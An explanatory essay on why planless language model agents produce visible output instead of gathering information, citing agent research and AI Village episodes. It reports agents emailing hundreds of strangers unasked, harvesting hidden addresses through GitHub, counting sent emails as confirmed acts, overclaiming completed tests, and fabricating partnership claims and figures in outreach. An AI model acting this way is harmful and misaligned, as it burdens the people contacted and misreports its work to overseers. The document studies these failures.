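# Visible output and information gathering in language model agents that lack a plan

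## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A language model is a system that produces text by predicting what comes next. A language model agent is a program in which such a model chooses actions one at a time and receives the result of each. The actions may be computer commands, web searches, file edits or messages to people. These agents write software, answer customers, operate web browsers and carry out research. Users often set a goal without saying what to do first or when the work is finished.

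One hypothesis is that language model agents without a plan fall back on visible output, such as emails, documents, code edits and other products that an observer can see and count without knowing whether they served the goal. The alternative is information gathering, which includes asking, searching, reading or testing to reduce uncertainty about the goal or the situation. The hypothesis may be false, or true only of some agents under some instructions, and counting emails is not enough to determine whether it holds.

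### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and determines when the model runs again. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarizes this as agent = model + harness. Tools are operations that the harness carries out at the model's request, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web.

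Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

- The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request.
- The model reads the prompt and produces either a tool call or a message to the user.
- After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
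- The cycle ends when the model produces a message and no tool call.

The closing message may be a report of finished work or a question. In this design, an agent has to stop working to ask the user something. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has the same two branches, a tool call or a final delivery.

An agent's memory includes the context window, which is the text the model can take in at one call. When a long run fills the window, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes a scratchpad for work in progress and a long-term store, such as a database.

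A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and the results it saw. Anthropic's testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, if an agent says in its last message that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

### Four ways to lack a plan

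A plan is a sequence of steps that an agent has reason to think will reach the goal. An agent can lack one in four quite different situations.

The agent may have no goal. One experiment in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with the string "xxxx" but kept the available actions and the option of asking a question. Without a stated task, no action in the environment could count as progress, so the sensible response is to ask or wait.

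A goal is underspecified when its wording leaves open something that changes which action is right. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book a flight to London that omits the budget, the preferred departure time and the user's tolerance for layovers. Few of the many bookings that fit this request would suit the traveller. The user knows the missing facts, or records such as past bookings contain them, so the agent can ask for them (a clarifying question) or look them up. A missing detail that would not change the booking does not make the goal underspecified.

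Knowing the goal but not how to reach it is a different problem, and the user may not be able to help. *Failing to Explore* (2026) includes a task called HillSearch, in which the agent has a fixed number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden landscape and can locate it only by trying points. In other tasks, the goal is unknown too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and what counts as winning.

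Finally, a goal can be clear and have an obvious first step but no stopping signal, meaning evidence available to the agent that it has reached the goal or that more work would not be useful. Passing tests provide this signal for "make the failing tests pass", but "improve the documentation" has none, since there is always another page to write. In a loop like that of Codex, work continues until the model stops calling tools, so without a signal the end point depends on the model's habits and the harness's limits. The agent may write ten pages that are exactly what the user needed and then fifty worthless ones, with nothing in the trace to show where the useful work ended.

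One request can have several of these gaps. "Raise awareness of our charity" doesn't specify an audience, has no proven method and has no end point. If an agent responds with two hundred emails, we can't tell from the number alone which gap produced them.

### Actions that do two jobs

In cognitive science, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) drew a similar contrast between producing and finding out. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* describes their study of people playing Tetris, the video game in which falling shapes must fit together at the bottom of the screen. Pragmatic actions bring a player physically closer to the goal, while epistemic actions uncover information that is hidden or hard to work out in the head. Players rotated pieces more often than the final placement required. A player might also push a piece to the left edge and back, which leaves the board unchanged but can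 help in judging where the piece will fit. Kirsh and Maglio argued that such moves improved performance, although a standard model of efficient play treats them as waste. Steps in an agent's trace that look superfluous may also be useful.

Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, objected that epistemic and pragmatic actions overlap so much that they may not be types of action in the same sense. The overlap is plain for agents. A programmer's test is a countable file, and it also shows whether the code works. A published prototype is a product, and it also draws reactions that private reading would not supply. It is therefore safer to treat producing output and gathering information as two functions that a single action can have.

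Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, measured how common the overlap is in ARC-AGI-3. They recorded people thinking aloud as they played, collected the published reasoning of language model agents on the same games, and had a model label the purpose of each stretch of play. In successful games the shares of actions were:

| Purpose of the action | People | Agents |
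|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a goal only | 47.2% | 57.1% |
| Gathering information only | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Both | 28.4% | 30.5% |

Agents that won therefore gathered information about as often as people who won, but they did it differently. Exploring something unfamiliar without a hypothesis made up 40.6% of people's information-seeking actions and 10.7% of agents'. These figures are evidence against any sweeping version of the output hypothesis, but they are a weak test of it because they cover only successful runs, and because agents playing a game have no emails or reports to write instead of making progress.

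Information gathering can also be unproductive. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) labels a step outside the direct path to success as exploratory if it tests, narrows or rules out a plausible possibility and changes what the agent knows. A failed command qualifies if it reveals a problem, such as a missing tool, and the agent adapts. Further attempts along a path the agent has already ruled out count as noise. An agent that rereads the same file ten times accomplishes as little as one that writes ten unwanted memos. Both may be cases of activity substitution, which means replacing work toward a goal with other work that is easier to do, count or show.

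### When a question is worth its cost

In decision theory, whether to find out more before acting depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something first compared with acting at once.

Suppose a request has two readings. The agent gives reading A a probability of 0.6 and reading B a probability of 0.4. The right product is worth 100 to the user and the wrong one 0. Asking the user a question reduces that value by 5 because of the time and annoyance, and the answer tells the agent which reading is right.

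- Acting at once on reading A is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.
- Asking first is worth 100 − 5 = 95.

The answer raises the expected result from 60 to 100, so the information is worth 40, or 35 after subtracting 5 for asking the question. Under Dong and colleagues' rule, the agent asks the question with the highest net value and acts as soon as no question has a net value above zero.

Let *p* be the agent's confidence in the likelier reading. Acting at once has an expected value of 100*p*, while asking is worth 95 whatever *p* is, so asking is better only when *p* is below 0.95. If an agent is 97% sure, acting at once has an expected value of 97, two more than asking. Acting without asking is therefore not in itself an error. Action bias is only the tendency to act when waiting, checking or doing nothing would be better.

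How confident the agent should be before it acts without asking depends on the stakes. If the right product is worth only 10, acting on a 60% guess yields 6 and asking yields 5, so the agent should guess. If the right product is worth 100 and the wrong one does damage worth −100, acting at 0.6 yields 20, and asking is better until confidence reaches 0.975. Asking about the colour of the packaging lowers the payoff by 5 and has no benefit if the colour wouldn't change what the agent does.

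*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds that the user can often look at the result and correct it. Most earlier work on clarification assumed that the conversation ends once the agent acts. In the example, suppose that a correction leads to the right product but reduces the value to the user by *k*. Acting on reading A first is then worth 100 − 0.4*k*, which is better than asking whenever *k* is less than 12.5. A quick draft that the user can fix in a minute may therefore be the best way to find out what the user wants. This reasoning doesn't apply to an email to a thousand strangers, because nobody can unsend it.

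All of this assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that is 97% confident in a guess with a 60% chance of being right can follow the rule perfectly and still act too soon.

### Rival explanations for a busy trace

Suppose a trace contains fifty documents and no questions. The agent may have been exploring sensibly, following habits from training, responding to pressure from the harness or the prompt, or unable to do something harder. It is seldom possible to tell which from the trace alone. Liu and colleagues note that a player who keeps pushing an object could be experimenting, carrying out a solution or persisting in a mistake. Even a successful trace doesn't show whether another action would have reached the same result with less effort. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) makes this comparison by returning to the same point in a run and trying the alternatives.

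If output is sensible exploration, later steps should use what earlier ones revealed, and behaviour should shift when the consequences of a mistake change. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a test of this sort on ambiguous questions, comparing a setting in which the agent's answer was final with one in which a simulated user could correct it. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, only their own method, which explicitly calculates the value of information, relied on corrections and asked less when correction was possible. The other methods asked more. The researchers also found that GPT-5.4 mini, working as an ordinary reasoning agent, sought very little clarification when its reasoning effort was set above low. It apparently used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer to a question that was still ambiguous.

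Habits would come largely from post-training, the training that follows after a model learns to predict text. In post-training, models can imitate demonstrations of good responses. They can also learn from preference labels, which record which of two responses a person or another model judged better, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. On scored tasks, the model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check such as a set of software tests scores the attempts, and training reinforces what the model did in the high-scoring ones. Any of these methods could favour output, because a finished product is easier to demonstrate, compare and score than a well-judged pause, but finding out whether they do requires evidence about the actual rewards. Training can also have the opposite effect. Dong and colleagues cite several projects that used preference training to make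 models ask for clarification. A trained habit should persist when the model is moved to a different harness. The cleanest test compares the model with its version from before the suspected training stage, in the same harness.

Testing for pressure from the harness requires the opposite experiment, in which the model stays fixed and its surroundings change. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares three forms of one software-repair harness in a set-up built on GPT-5.4 mini. With the original program code, the agent averaged 17.7 tool calls per task and solved 67% of the tasks. With the same policy written as plain instructions, it averaged 48.0 calls and solved 77%. When a separate system carried out the written policy, the average rose to 63.4 calls, more than three times the original figure, but the share of tasks solved was 73%. Some harnesses also include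 continuation rules, which restart the model when it would otherwise stop. An agent under such a rule may produce more simply because the rule keeps it from finishing.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes tests in which agents received reports of bugs that did not exist. The correct response was abstention, which means deliberately withholding an action because it would be wrong, useless or unjustified. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to extra high increased correct abstention only from 61.5% to 65.8%, a change smaller than the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. If the agents had edited code only because they thought too little, more thinking should have helped. The researchers attribute the behavior to the framing of the task, but they also suspect a gap in training. Training could still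 be a cause because a habit of treating every bug report as a demand for an edit would produce the same pattern.

If the cause is inability, the agent will fail even when the instructions directly ask it to gather information. In *Failing to Explore*, simple programs that explored first and then exploited what they had found beat the language models on every task and at every budget. In HillSearch, the small model Qwen2.5-7B often settled early on a local peak and spent its remaining queries nearby. Its trace would look busy because it searched poorly. Such limits depend on the model and harness. Liu and colleagues report that agents with well-designed harnesses now reach near-perfect scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

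An agent may also have the information it needs and fail to use it, a possibility that measurements of goal-directedness address more broadly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, placed the model gpt-oss-20b in a small text maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. From the model's internal activity they estimated what it took its situation to be, and from its choices they estimated which positions it valued. They then split the expected loss from each action into two parts:

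expected loss = belief-action gap + value of perfect information

The method divides the model's loss into two parts. The gap is the loss from choosing a worse action than the best one available given the model's own beliefs, and the value of perfect information is the loss from being unsure of the true situation. When the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, the gap averaged 0.467 and the value of perfect information 0.214. After reasoning, the gap fell to 0.268 and the value of perfect information rose to 0.314. In three wall collisions the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked and chose that direction anyway, so more information would not have prevented those moves. The method needs a world in which researchers know every possible state, so nobody can yet apply it directly to an agent with an email account.

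Any of these experiments can mislead if it includes only cases where the agent should hold back. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* suggests checking whether an agent asks a clarifying question instead of guessing when a prompt is underspecified. An agent that asks about everything would get a perfect score on that check alone. Anthropic faced the same problem with web search, where testing only whether a model searches when it should can produce one that searches for almost everything, so it added questions that the model should answer from memory. A fair test of the output hypothesis also needs tasks where the agent should go ahead with the work.

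## Agents told to do acts of kindness sent hundreds of emails

In the last full week of December 2025, ten language model agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were told to do random acts of kindness. They mostly sent thank-you emails to strangers, some of whom complained. The agents seem to have produced visible output instead of trying to find out what people wanted, and enough of the record survives to check whether this is true.

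### How the AI Village works

The Village belongs to AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, according to AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*. It has run on weekdays since April 2025. Adam Binksmith, who helped create the set-up, writes in *How the AI Village works* that each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, a Google account that includes Gmail, and an account on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agents share a group chat and can in principle do anything a person can do with a computer.

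The agents work in a loop like that of Codex. Their actions include clicks and chat messages, and the result is usually a screenshot. Codex can end its loop with a closing message, but the Village loop continues until the day's hours are over. About every 40 actions, the harness encourages the agent to write notes for later use, and a fresh session then starts from those notes. The notes carry over from one goal to the next.

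The organisers usually set a new goal on Monday by posting it in the chat and repeating it in the agents' standing instructions. They then send perhaps one to four steering messages a week. Viewers could also write in the chat until 2025, when the organisers closed it to them to see what the agents would do alone.

In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Shoshannah Tekofsky calls the results "existence proofs, not controlled measurements". They show that a behaviour can happen, but not how often it would happen again. Each model has one copy in the Village, with one accumulated set of notes, so nobody can tell whether a habit comes from the model or from its notes. The agents also influence each other, and the whole group once lost more than eight hours to a contact list that one agent had invented. No second group worked on the same goal under different instructions.

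### The goal and the first four days

In a message on 22 December, Binksmith told the agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could between them by the end of the week, for a variety of people. They had to "get confirmation that the act of kindness is appreciated for it to count". He recommended working in many directions in parallel and warned them not to all work on the same attempt.

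The fullest account of what followed is AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), but it should be read with some care. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the narrative, and the notes to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* warn that the models producing these summaries have no access to the agents' computer sessions, where the agents read and send email. One summary of an earlier goal, on AI Digest's Village timeline, wrongly reports "zero responses" from the charities the agents had emailed; AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a post by the organisers, describes two rejections from one of them. A better source for Christmas Day is *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025) by the programmer Simon Willison, who downloaded the raw logs and reconstructed one email almost minute by minute.

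According to the summary, the agents divided up the work within minutes on 22 December. Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank people in the AI community, Claude Opus 4.5 would write to maintainers of open-source software, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs on GitHub. Opus sent its first email to Denis Pushkarev, who maintains a widely used JavaScript library. The agents set up tracking spreadsheets and a procedure called "Law M" for proving that an email had been sent. One agent announced that all nine teammates had been "appreciated", although the goal was about humans.

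On 23 December the agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 found some replies. Binksmith had pointed out a limitation of something the agent had made, and Isaac Druin had sent detailed feedback. Most other recipients had not replied. The emails continued, including a batch to craft bloggers.

On Christmas Eve, Haiku wrote to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and to the investor Paul Graham, among others. Opus worked out that adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on GitHub reveals its author's email address, even when the author's profile hides it. On Christmas Day, Haiku wrote to the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Geoffrey Hinton.

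The summary gives these counts, to which Willison's logs add the three emails from Opus on Christmas morning:

| Date | Haiku | Opus | Sonnet | Running total of "verified acts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December | 24 | 11 | not given | not given |
| 23 December | 31 | 12 | 14 | not given |
| 24 December | not given | not given | not given | 118 |
| 25 December | not given | at least 3 | not given | 157 |

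It is unclear whether the 157 emails were Haiku's alone or every agent's combined. The summary gives the total right after describing Haiku's emails, and a later profile, AI Digest's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, credits Haiku alone with over a hundred appreciation emails that week. If all 157 were Haiku's, the agents in the table sent close to 200 between them. Otherwise, the "hundreds" in the summary's headline is an exaggeration. A recount from the logs would show which reading is correct.

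The email that Willison reconstructed went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. At 18:37 UTC Opus reported finding Pike's address with the ".patch" method. Its first computer session ended before it had written anything, a second ended after it had written the subject line, and a third after the body. At 18:43 it clicked Send and went through the checks in Law M. Gmail displayed "Message sent", the count in the Sent folder rose from 58 to 59, and the email was at the top of the folder with the right time. Opus then declared "Act #3 COMPLETE" and began looking for a fourth recipient. Its first two emails that morning had gone to Anders Hejlsberg, the designer of C#, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python.

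The summary includes only one confirmed positive response by the end of Christmas Day, from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, a chair-caning business. That is one in 157, or about 0.6%. The true rate may be higher, because the summary would omit any warm reply that no agent mentioned in the chat.

### Complaints and new rules

The JavaScript developer Dan Abramov wrote back that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed the subject. Van Rossum replied, "Stop." Pike posted his email on the social network Bluesky with an obscene message to those responsible, adding, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Besides the unwanted mail, he objected to the money and equipment that the AI industry consumes and to a machine thanking him for striving for simpler software, so asking permission first would probably not have made the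 email welcome.

Willison agreed that thank-you notes from AI systems can't feel meaningful, but he mainly criticised the organisers for letting agents write to strangers without human review. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* made the same argument from within the email industry, saying that a message no human decided to send is almost certainly spam. Willison (2026) later repeated the point about another experiment, arguing that a human operator should be involved in any outbound action that affects other people.

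Binksmith answered that the agents had not emailed many people until recently. He thought the time wasted was minimal but conceded that the organisers should have acted sooner, when agents wrote to organisations during an earlier goal. He also said that reactions had been more negative than the team would have predicted. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Tom Hawking quotes him defending the project as a whole on the grounds that it is valuable to observe how agents approach open-ended goals.

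At 18:00 UTC on 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. Some of them began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, and 37 minutes later he also ruled out unrequested code changes and comments on GitHub.

The agents most likely found the complaints about ten minutes after the ban, although in the summary the complaints arrive on Christmas Day and the rules follow. The summary dates both complaints to 18:10 on 25 December, but Opus emailed van Rossum at 18:28 that day, so his reply came later unless another agent had already written to him. An agent quoted under the same heading also remarks that the complaints validate "Adam's new policy", which did not exist until the 26th. If the agents did find the complaints after the ban, they stopped because the organiser told them to, and nobody knows whether the complaints alone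 would have stopped them.

Unable to use email or GitHub, several agents wrote "Pull-Based, Consent-Centric Kindness: A Field Guide for AI Village", with technical appendices and a decision tree for judging kindness projects. The content was sensible, but the guide was another document, read mainly by other agents.

Atlas Goldberg, an outsider who had contacted Opus about an interview, suggested a more promising idea, a site where people could ask for help. Within hours the agents built a working web form with consent checkboxes and a limit on the number of requests. They asked Binksmith for approval and checked Gmail through the afternoon, but received no answer before the goal ended.

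The organisers have since added a tool through which agents must request approval before contacting people who haven't written to them. The organisers approve a message only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. The field guide seems to have had less effect than the rule. According to its profile, Haiku emailed well-known academics without approval during a 2026 goal and was told to stop.

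### What counted as an act

Under Binksmith's rule, an act counted once a recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, but Opus counted an act once the email was in its Sent folder. The Law M checks were thorough but covered only delivery.

There was a good reason to check delivery. A later profile, AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes a recurring failure in which Opus typed an email, ended the session and never clicked Send. Three sessions ended early in just this way before the email to Pike went out. Law M was therefore real information gathering, as was the search for addresses. The agents put effort into finding out whether and how they could send an email, and very little into whether anyone wanted it. Several cheap steps could have told them:

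- They could have asked Binksmith whether an unanswered email counted. He was reachable, as his reply to DeepSeek showed.
- They could have put a question in the email. The one to Pike contained none. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote to The Carpentries, a charity that teaches research computing, with "no reply needed" in the subject line, which waived the confirmation that the act required.
- They could have treated a hidden email address as a sign that its owner did not want mail from strangers.
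- They could have looked for people who had already asked for help, as they did on the last day with the web form.
- They could have sent a small batch and waited. Haiku and Opus sent 35 emails on the first day. If one recipient in ten were going to confirm within a day, the chance of hearing from none of them would be 0.9 to the power of 35, or about 2.5%. Christmas slows replies, so a day's silence was weaker evidence than that, but three days of it should have changed the approach.

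Under the stated rule, the agents would have lost almost nothing by waiting for replies, because an unanswered email counted for zero. But they had switched from counting appreciation to counting each email sent as one act, so by their measure an hour of waiting meant an hour of lost acts.

### Other explanations for the emails

The instructions partly explain why the agents sent so many emails. The ten agents were told to do as many acts as possible by a deadline and urged to work in parallel. A person given the same brief might also have used email. The agents partly followed the advice not to cluster, since they divided up the kinds of people they wrote to but didn't vary the method. The instructions are a weaker explanation for the change in what the agents counted, because the same message called for both quantity and confirmation.

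The agents also had few ways to meet anyone who wanted help. Viewers could no longer write in the chat, and agents can't do physical favors such as carrying someone's shopping. But Tekofsky reports that the agents did answer requests from viewers and give technical support during the week, which the summary's emphasis on email obscures. The web form took an afternoon to build and could have gone up on the first day, although it might have attracted nobody.

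The harness may also have contributed, because it kept starting new sessions that each began from notes. The notes Opus left itself on Christmas morning gave the number of the current act, the remaining steps and the target number of emails in the Sent folder. Notes like these make sending the next email the obvious thing to do. Opus could have waited instead, since the Village's logs list waiting among the actions available to agents.

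The emails do not look much like exploration. If the agents had been testing whether people liked thank-you notes, they should have changed their approach on the third day, after two days of silence. Instead, they got better at finding addresses and chose more famous recipients.

A simpler possibility is that the agents misjudged how strangers would feel. Binksmith writes that agents often overestimate the value of their messages to recipients, or don't consider it at all. An agent that overestimates the value has a false belief, which evidence such as a low reply rate should correct. The same evidence would make no difference to an agent that never considers the recipient. The organisers also misjudged the reaction, so a false belief would not be unique to machines. Asking each agent to predict, before it sent anything, how many recipients would reply with thanks would help to distinguish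 overestimating the value from ignoring it.

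## Documents and procedures that displaced the goal

The AI Village agents sent the kindness emails outside the group. But in many other weeks, they wrote plans, trackers, rules and reports that hardly anyone outside the group read, and made little progress on the goal the organisers had set.

A plan for a fundraiser counts as information gathering if it changes what the agents do next. The doubtful cases are those where the agents could already have started and another page of the plan would not have changed their first step.

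### Preparation without a start

On 18 July 2025 the organisers asked the agents to design a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for pursuing open-ended goals, and to test themselves on it. According to AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet independently wrote nearly identical frameworks with the same name. The agents then wrote task descriptions, scoring rubrics and categories. After ten days, Binksmith told them that they had "almost entirely spent time writing and editing Google Docs" and that he would love to see them do things. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote this narrative, describes the ten days as two weeks.

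Opus 4 changed course at once. It began building small working programs, at about 25 minutes each, and ten days later it had counted fifty completed benchmarks. Its model, notes and computer had not changed, so inability doesn't explain why it had been writing documents. The count is doubtful, however, because Tekofsky reports that Opus 4 claimed more than 50 completed tests but had done only a fraction of them. Binksmith's message may have led it to switch from one countable product to another. Meanwhile, o3 set out to restore a single deleted row of the shared scoresheet and was still scrolling through the sheet's version history when the goal ended two weeks later.

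In September the agents had two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes a design with 18 conditions and five scenarios, which required 90 versions of the test material. The agents calculated that they needed 126 participants, or seven per condition. After four days of this, a member of the Village team told them to start running the experiment. They eventually collected 39 responses. When one of the Claude agents exported the data, it found no record of each participant's condition. The form had asked for the last digit of each person's birth year, which was supposed to determine the condition, but nobody had built the step that used it.

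Excessive planning was only part of the problem. CAPTCHAs, which websites use to keep out automated programs, blocked some of the agents' recruitment, and emails to more than 25 professors produced almost no participants. The missing conditions are stronger evidence of the agents' own failings, because no website caused them. Despite all their preparation, the agents skipped the easiest check available, which was to compare one trial response with the plan. That would have revealed the fault within minutes.

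Agents drifted even when they could measure their progress, so the lack of a running score might not explain why they drifted from these goals. The Village's first goal was to raise as much money as possible for charity, and the agents could have checked the total at any time. Four agents raised $1,984 in 38 days, but in its timeline, AI Digest faults them for writing coordination documents instead of fundraising. The timeline also records that o3 spent a week in August looking through browser history for a spreadsheet when the goal was to complete as many games as possible.

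Tekofsky calls o3 and GPT-5 "notorious" for neglecting assigned goals in favour of spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. Because the habit continued through several changes of goal, it probably comes more from the agents than from the goals. OpenAI made both models, so their training may be a cause, but the habit could also come from the notes they carried from one goal to the next or the chat they both read.

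### A week without documents

In October, after seeing the agents produce too many documents, Binksmith let each agent pick any goal for the week that didn't involve creating documents or spreadsheets (AI Digest, *Choose your own goal!*, 2025). He also told them not to track or report supposed software bugs. The agents had often clicked in the wrong place and blamed the software, and in one September week they had abandoned a debate tournament to record such bugs, 48% of which could not be reproduced.

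Most of the agents found other things to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of generative art (images drawn by a program). o3 worked on a bot to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to automate a news digest. GPT-5 archived AI research papers and verified each file with a checksum, a code that changes if the file does. On the third day, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote an "AI Ethics and Governance Framework" and then a retrospective on the Village's first 190 days.

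The ban evidently worked on several agents, so the wording of a goal can redirect this behaviour. It is less clear whether the art was any better than a spreadsheet. Sonnet 4.5 had chosen to make art, so the art did not displace its goal. The week also gives some evidence against a constant tendency to produce output, because Binksmith repeatedly had to tell agents to stop waiting around.

Binksmith did not forbid documents when the agents next chose their own goals, in December. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro began an "Atlas of Friction", a classification of supposed bugs with names such as "The Toast Blockade". Binksmith explained that the agents were almost certainly making input errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this and concluded that further documentation would waste time, but Gemini 3 Pro wrote a "User Guide to a Stable Reality". The agents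 also produced an 11,000-word protocol for managing memory that week. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 built a working dashboard, and Claude Opus 4.5 spent much of its time corresponding with people.

Binksmith had also suggested that the agents empty their inboxes, since people had written to them hoping for a reply. According to Tekofsky, Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once, which emptied the inbox but left those people without a reply.

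### How a scavenger hunt became a data platform

The agents seldom decided outright to abandon a goal. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, gives a detailed example of how they drifted in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. It comes from a break between goals in August 2025, when the organisers had given the agents a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks and encouraged them to think about how they might use it.

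Opus 4 proposed a work of art visible from a satellite. Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a scavenger hunt, which people could have played. The agents then praised one another's ideas as "brilliant" and proposed adding buried time capsules, a story passed between continents, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and a schedule that followed the sun through 24 time zones. o3 began a flowchart and planned a dashboard, three datasets and a backup system for submissions by email. All this took five minutes, and the result was called the Global Data Mosaic.

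Kozobarich points out that each step made sense given the one before. A global hunt needs locations, locations need records, and records are easier to read on a dashboard. The agents only had to ask whether an addition would help the current version of the project, so nobody asked whether the project was still worth doing or whether a smaller version could already start. Each added part also made success less likely. If a project needs ten parts and each has a 90% chance of working, all ten will work only about 35% of the time.

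The agents also had no signal to stop. A scavenger hunt has no obvious end point, whether it has four locations or forty, and in a group that praises every proposal, no one has a reason to call it complete. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later described the tendency as a drift towards "locally-sensible actions that are globally thesis-inconsistent".

However, five minutes of extravagant ideas is a reasonable response to an invitation to brainstorm. Kozobarich writes that the project collapsed under its own weight, but the timeline suggests that it failed because of ordinary technical problems, which might have stopped even a modest scavenger hunt. The agents had already cut the Mosaic down to a data collection project with photo submissions, and then spent two full days failing to share a working link to its form. After a human found the right address, some agents couldn't type in the form's fields.

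In Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, the political scientist Andy Hall describes giving a group of Claude-powered agents a fixed pool of tokens to allocate in each session. The agents had different goals and personalities, and together they wanted more tokens than were available. They had to propose, debate and vote on policies, and Hall encouraged them to design a constitution as they went. After twelve sessions, the constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and the agents were spending nearly all their plenary time on procedural amendments.

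Kozobarich treats this as another case of preparation displacing the objective. Hall's encouragement weakens the comparison, because writing a constitution was part of what he had asked for. Procedure also mattered because the agents were competing for scarce tokens, and a voting rule can decide who gets them. But the agents kept amending the constitution even after saying they worried that they had created procedural weaknesses they could no longer track.

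Hall then ran a different legislature with his students at Stanford. The agents could vote, make statements and pay one another for votes on three fixed proposals, but they had no constitution to extend. Under these rules, the wasted effort took the form of payments, as many agents spent tokens on others that were already voting their way. Hall and his co-authors leave open whether the agents had misunderstood majority voting, which would make this a plain mistake.

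### Notes that keep the conclusion and lose the doubt

Kozobarich explains that a Village agent carries notes from session to session, and when they grow too long, it summarises them and continues from the shorter version. The summary easily preserves a statement such as "I checked the document thoroughly", but may omit what the agent checked and what it was still unsure about. During a session the agent can compare its belief with its log of actions, but after several rounds of summarising it has only the conclusion.

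Summaries of this kind probably favour documents over other work, because a finished onboarding guide is easier to record as progress than a morning spent learning that nobody wants the product. The documents seldom helped later sessions. Kozobarich found that the agents wrote guides for newcomers without directing newcomers to them, and compiled lessons that they later had to learn again. The agents can now search the Village's history, but she reports that they still do not routinely use the old records.

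In October 2025 a memory of this kind did more serious damage. The goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) describes three days of building a website that screens people for benefits they might be entitled to, followed by emails to more than 50 non-profit organisations. Kozobarich traces what happened to one reply:

1. Heifer International, a development charity, sent a polite and probably automated rejection.
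2. The agents reinterpreted the reply as "social proof", meaning evidence that others valued their screener.
3. They wrote this into memory as something to include in all future outreach.
4. By the end of the campaign they were telling prospects that Heifer's teams used the screener to check eligibility for more than 100 million people, and that it cut manual screening time by 90%.

Lost context can explain how a rejection turned into a vague endorsement, but not where the figures came from, which the agents must have invented at some point. Tekofsky estimates that the agents tried to send about 300 emails during this goal and the next, which was to build a popular puzzle game. Most contained fabricated claims about partnerships or the game's popularity, although only dozens of the emails reached a real address. Her team also searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64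 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. The low count suggests that most of the false claims involved no stated plan to deceive, but an agent can intend to mislead without writing that down.

The rejection was also the most useful information the agents had received about demand for their screener. They could have asked Heifer, or any of the other organisations, what would have made the screener useful. Instead they used the reply to promote the existing product.

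The problem was milder in a more recent Village fundraiser, for Doctors Without Borders. The agents worried that people would not trust a campaign run by AI, so they relied on official donation links and public receipts and adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians." Kozobarich judges that they put more effort into building and promoting their verification than into reaching donors. She grants that outreach was harder for them. The rules now forbade messages to strangers, largely because of episodes like the kindness emails, and the agents hesitated to open social media accounts.

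Whether verification was the wrong priority depends on why people weren't donating. If many people visited the page and left without giving, mistrust was a plausible reason. If hardly anyone visited, better receipts could not have raised more money. Kozobarich gives no visitor numbers, but the agents could have looked for some before deciding what to build.

### What happened when a prompt encouraged output

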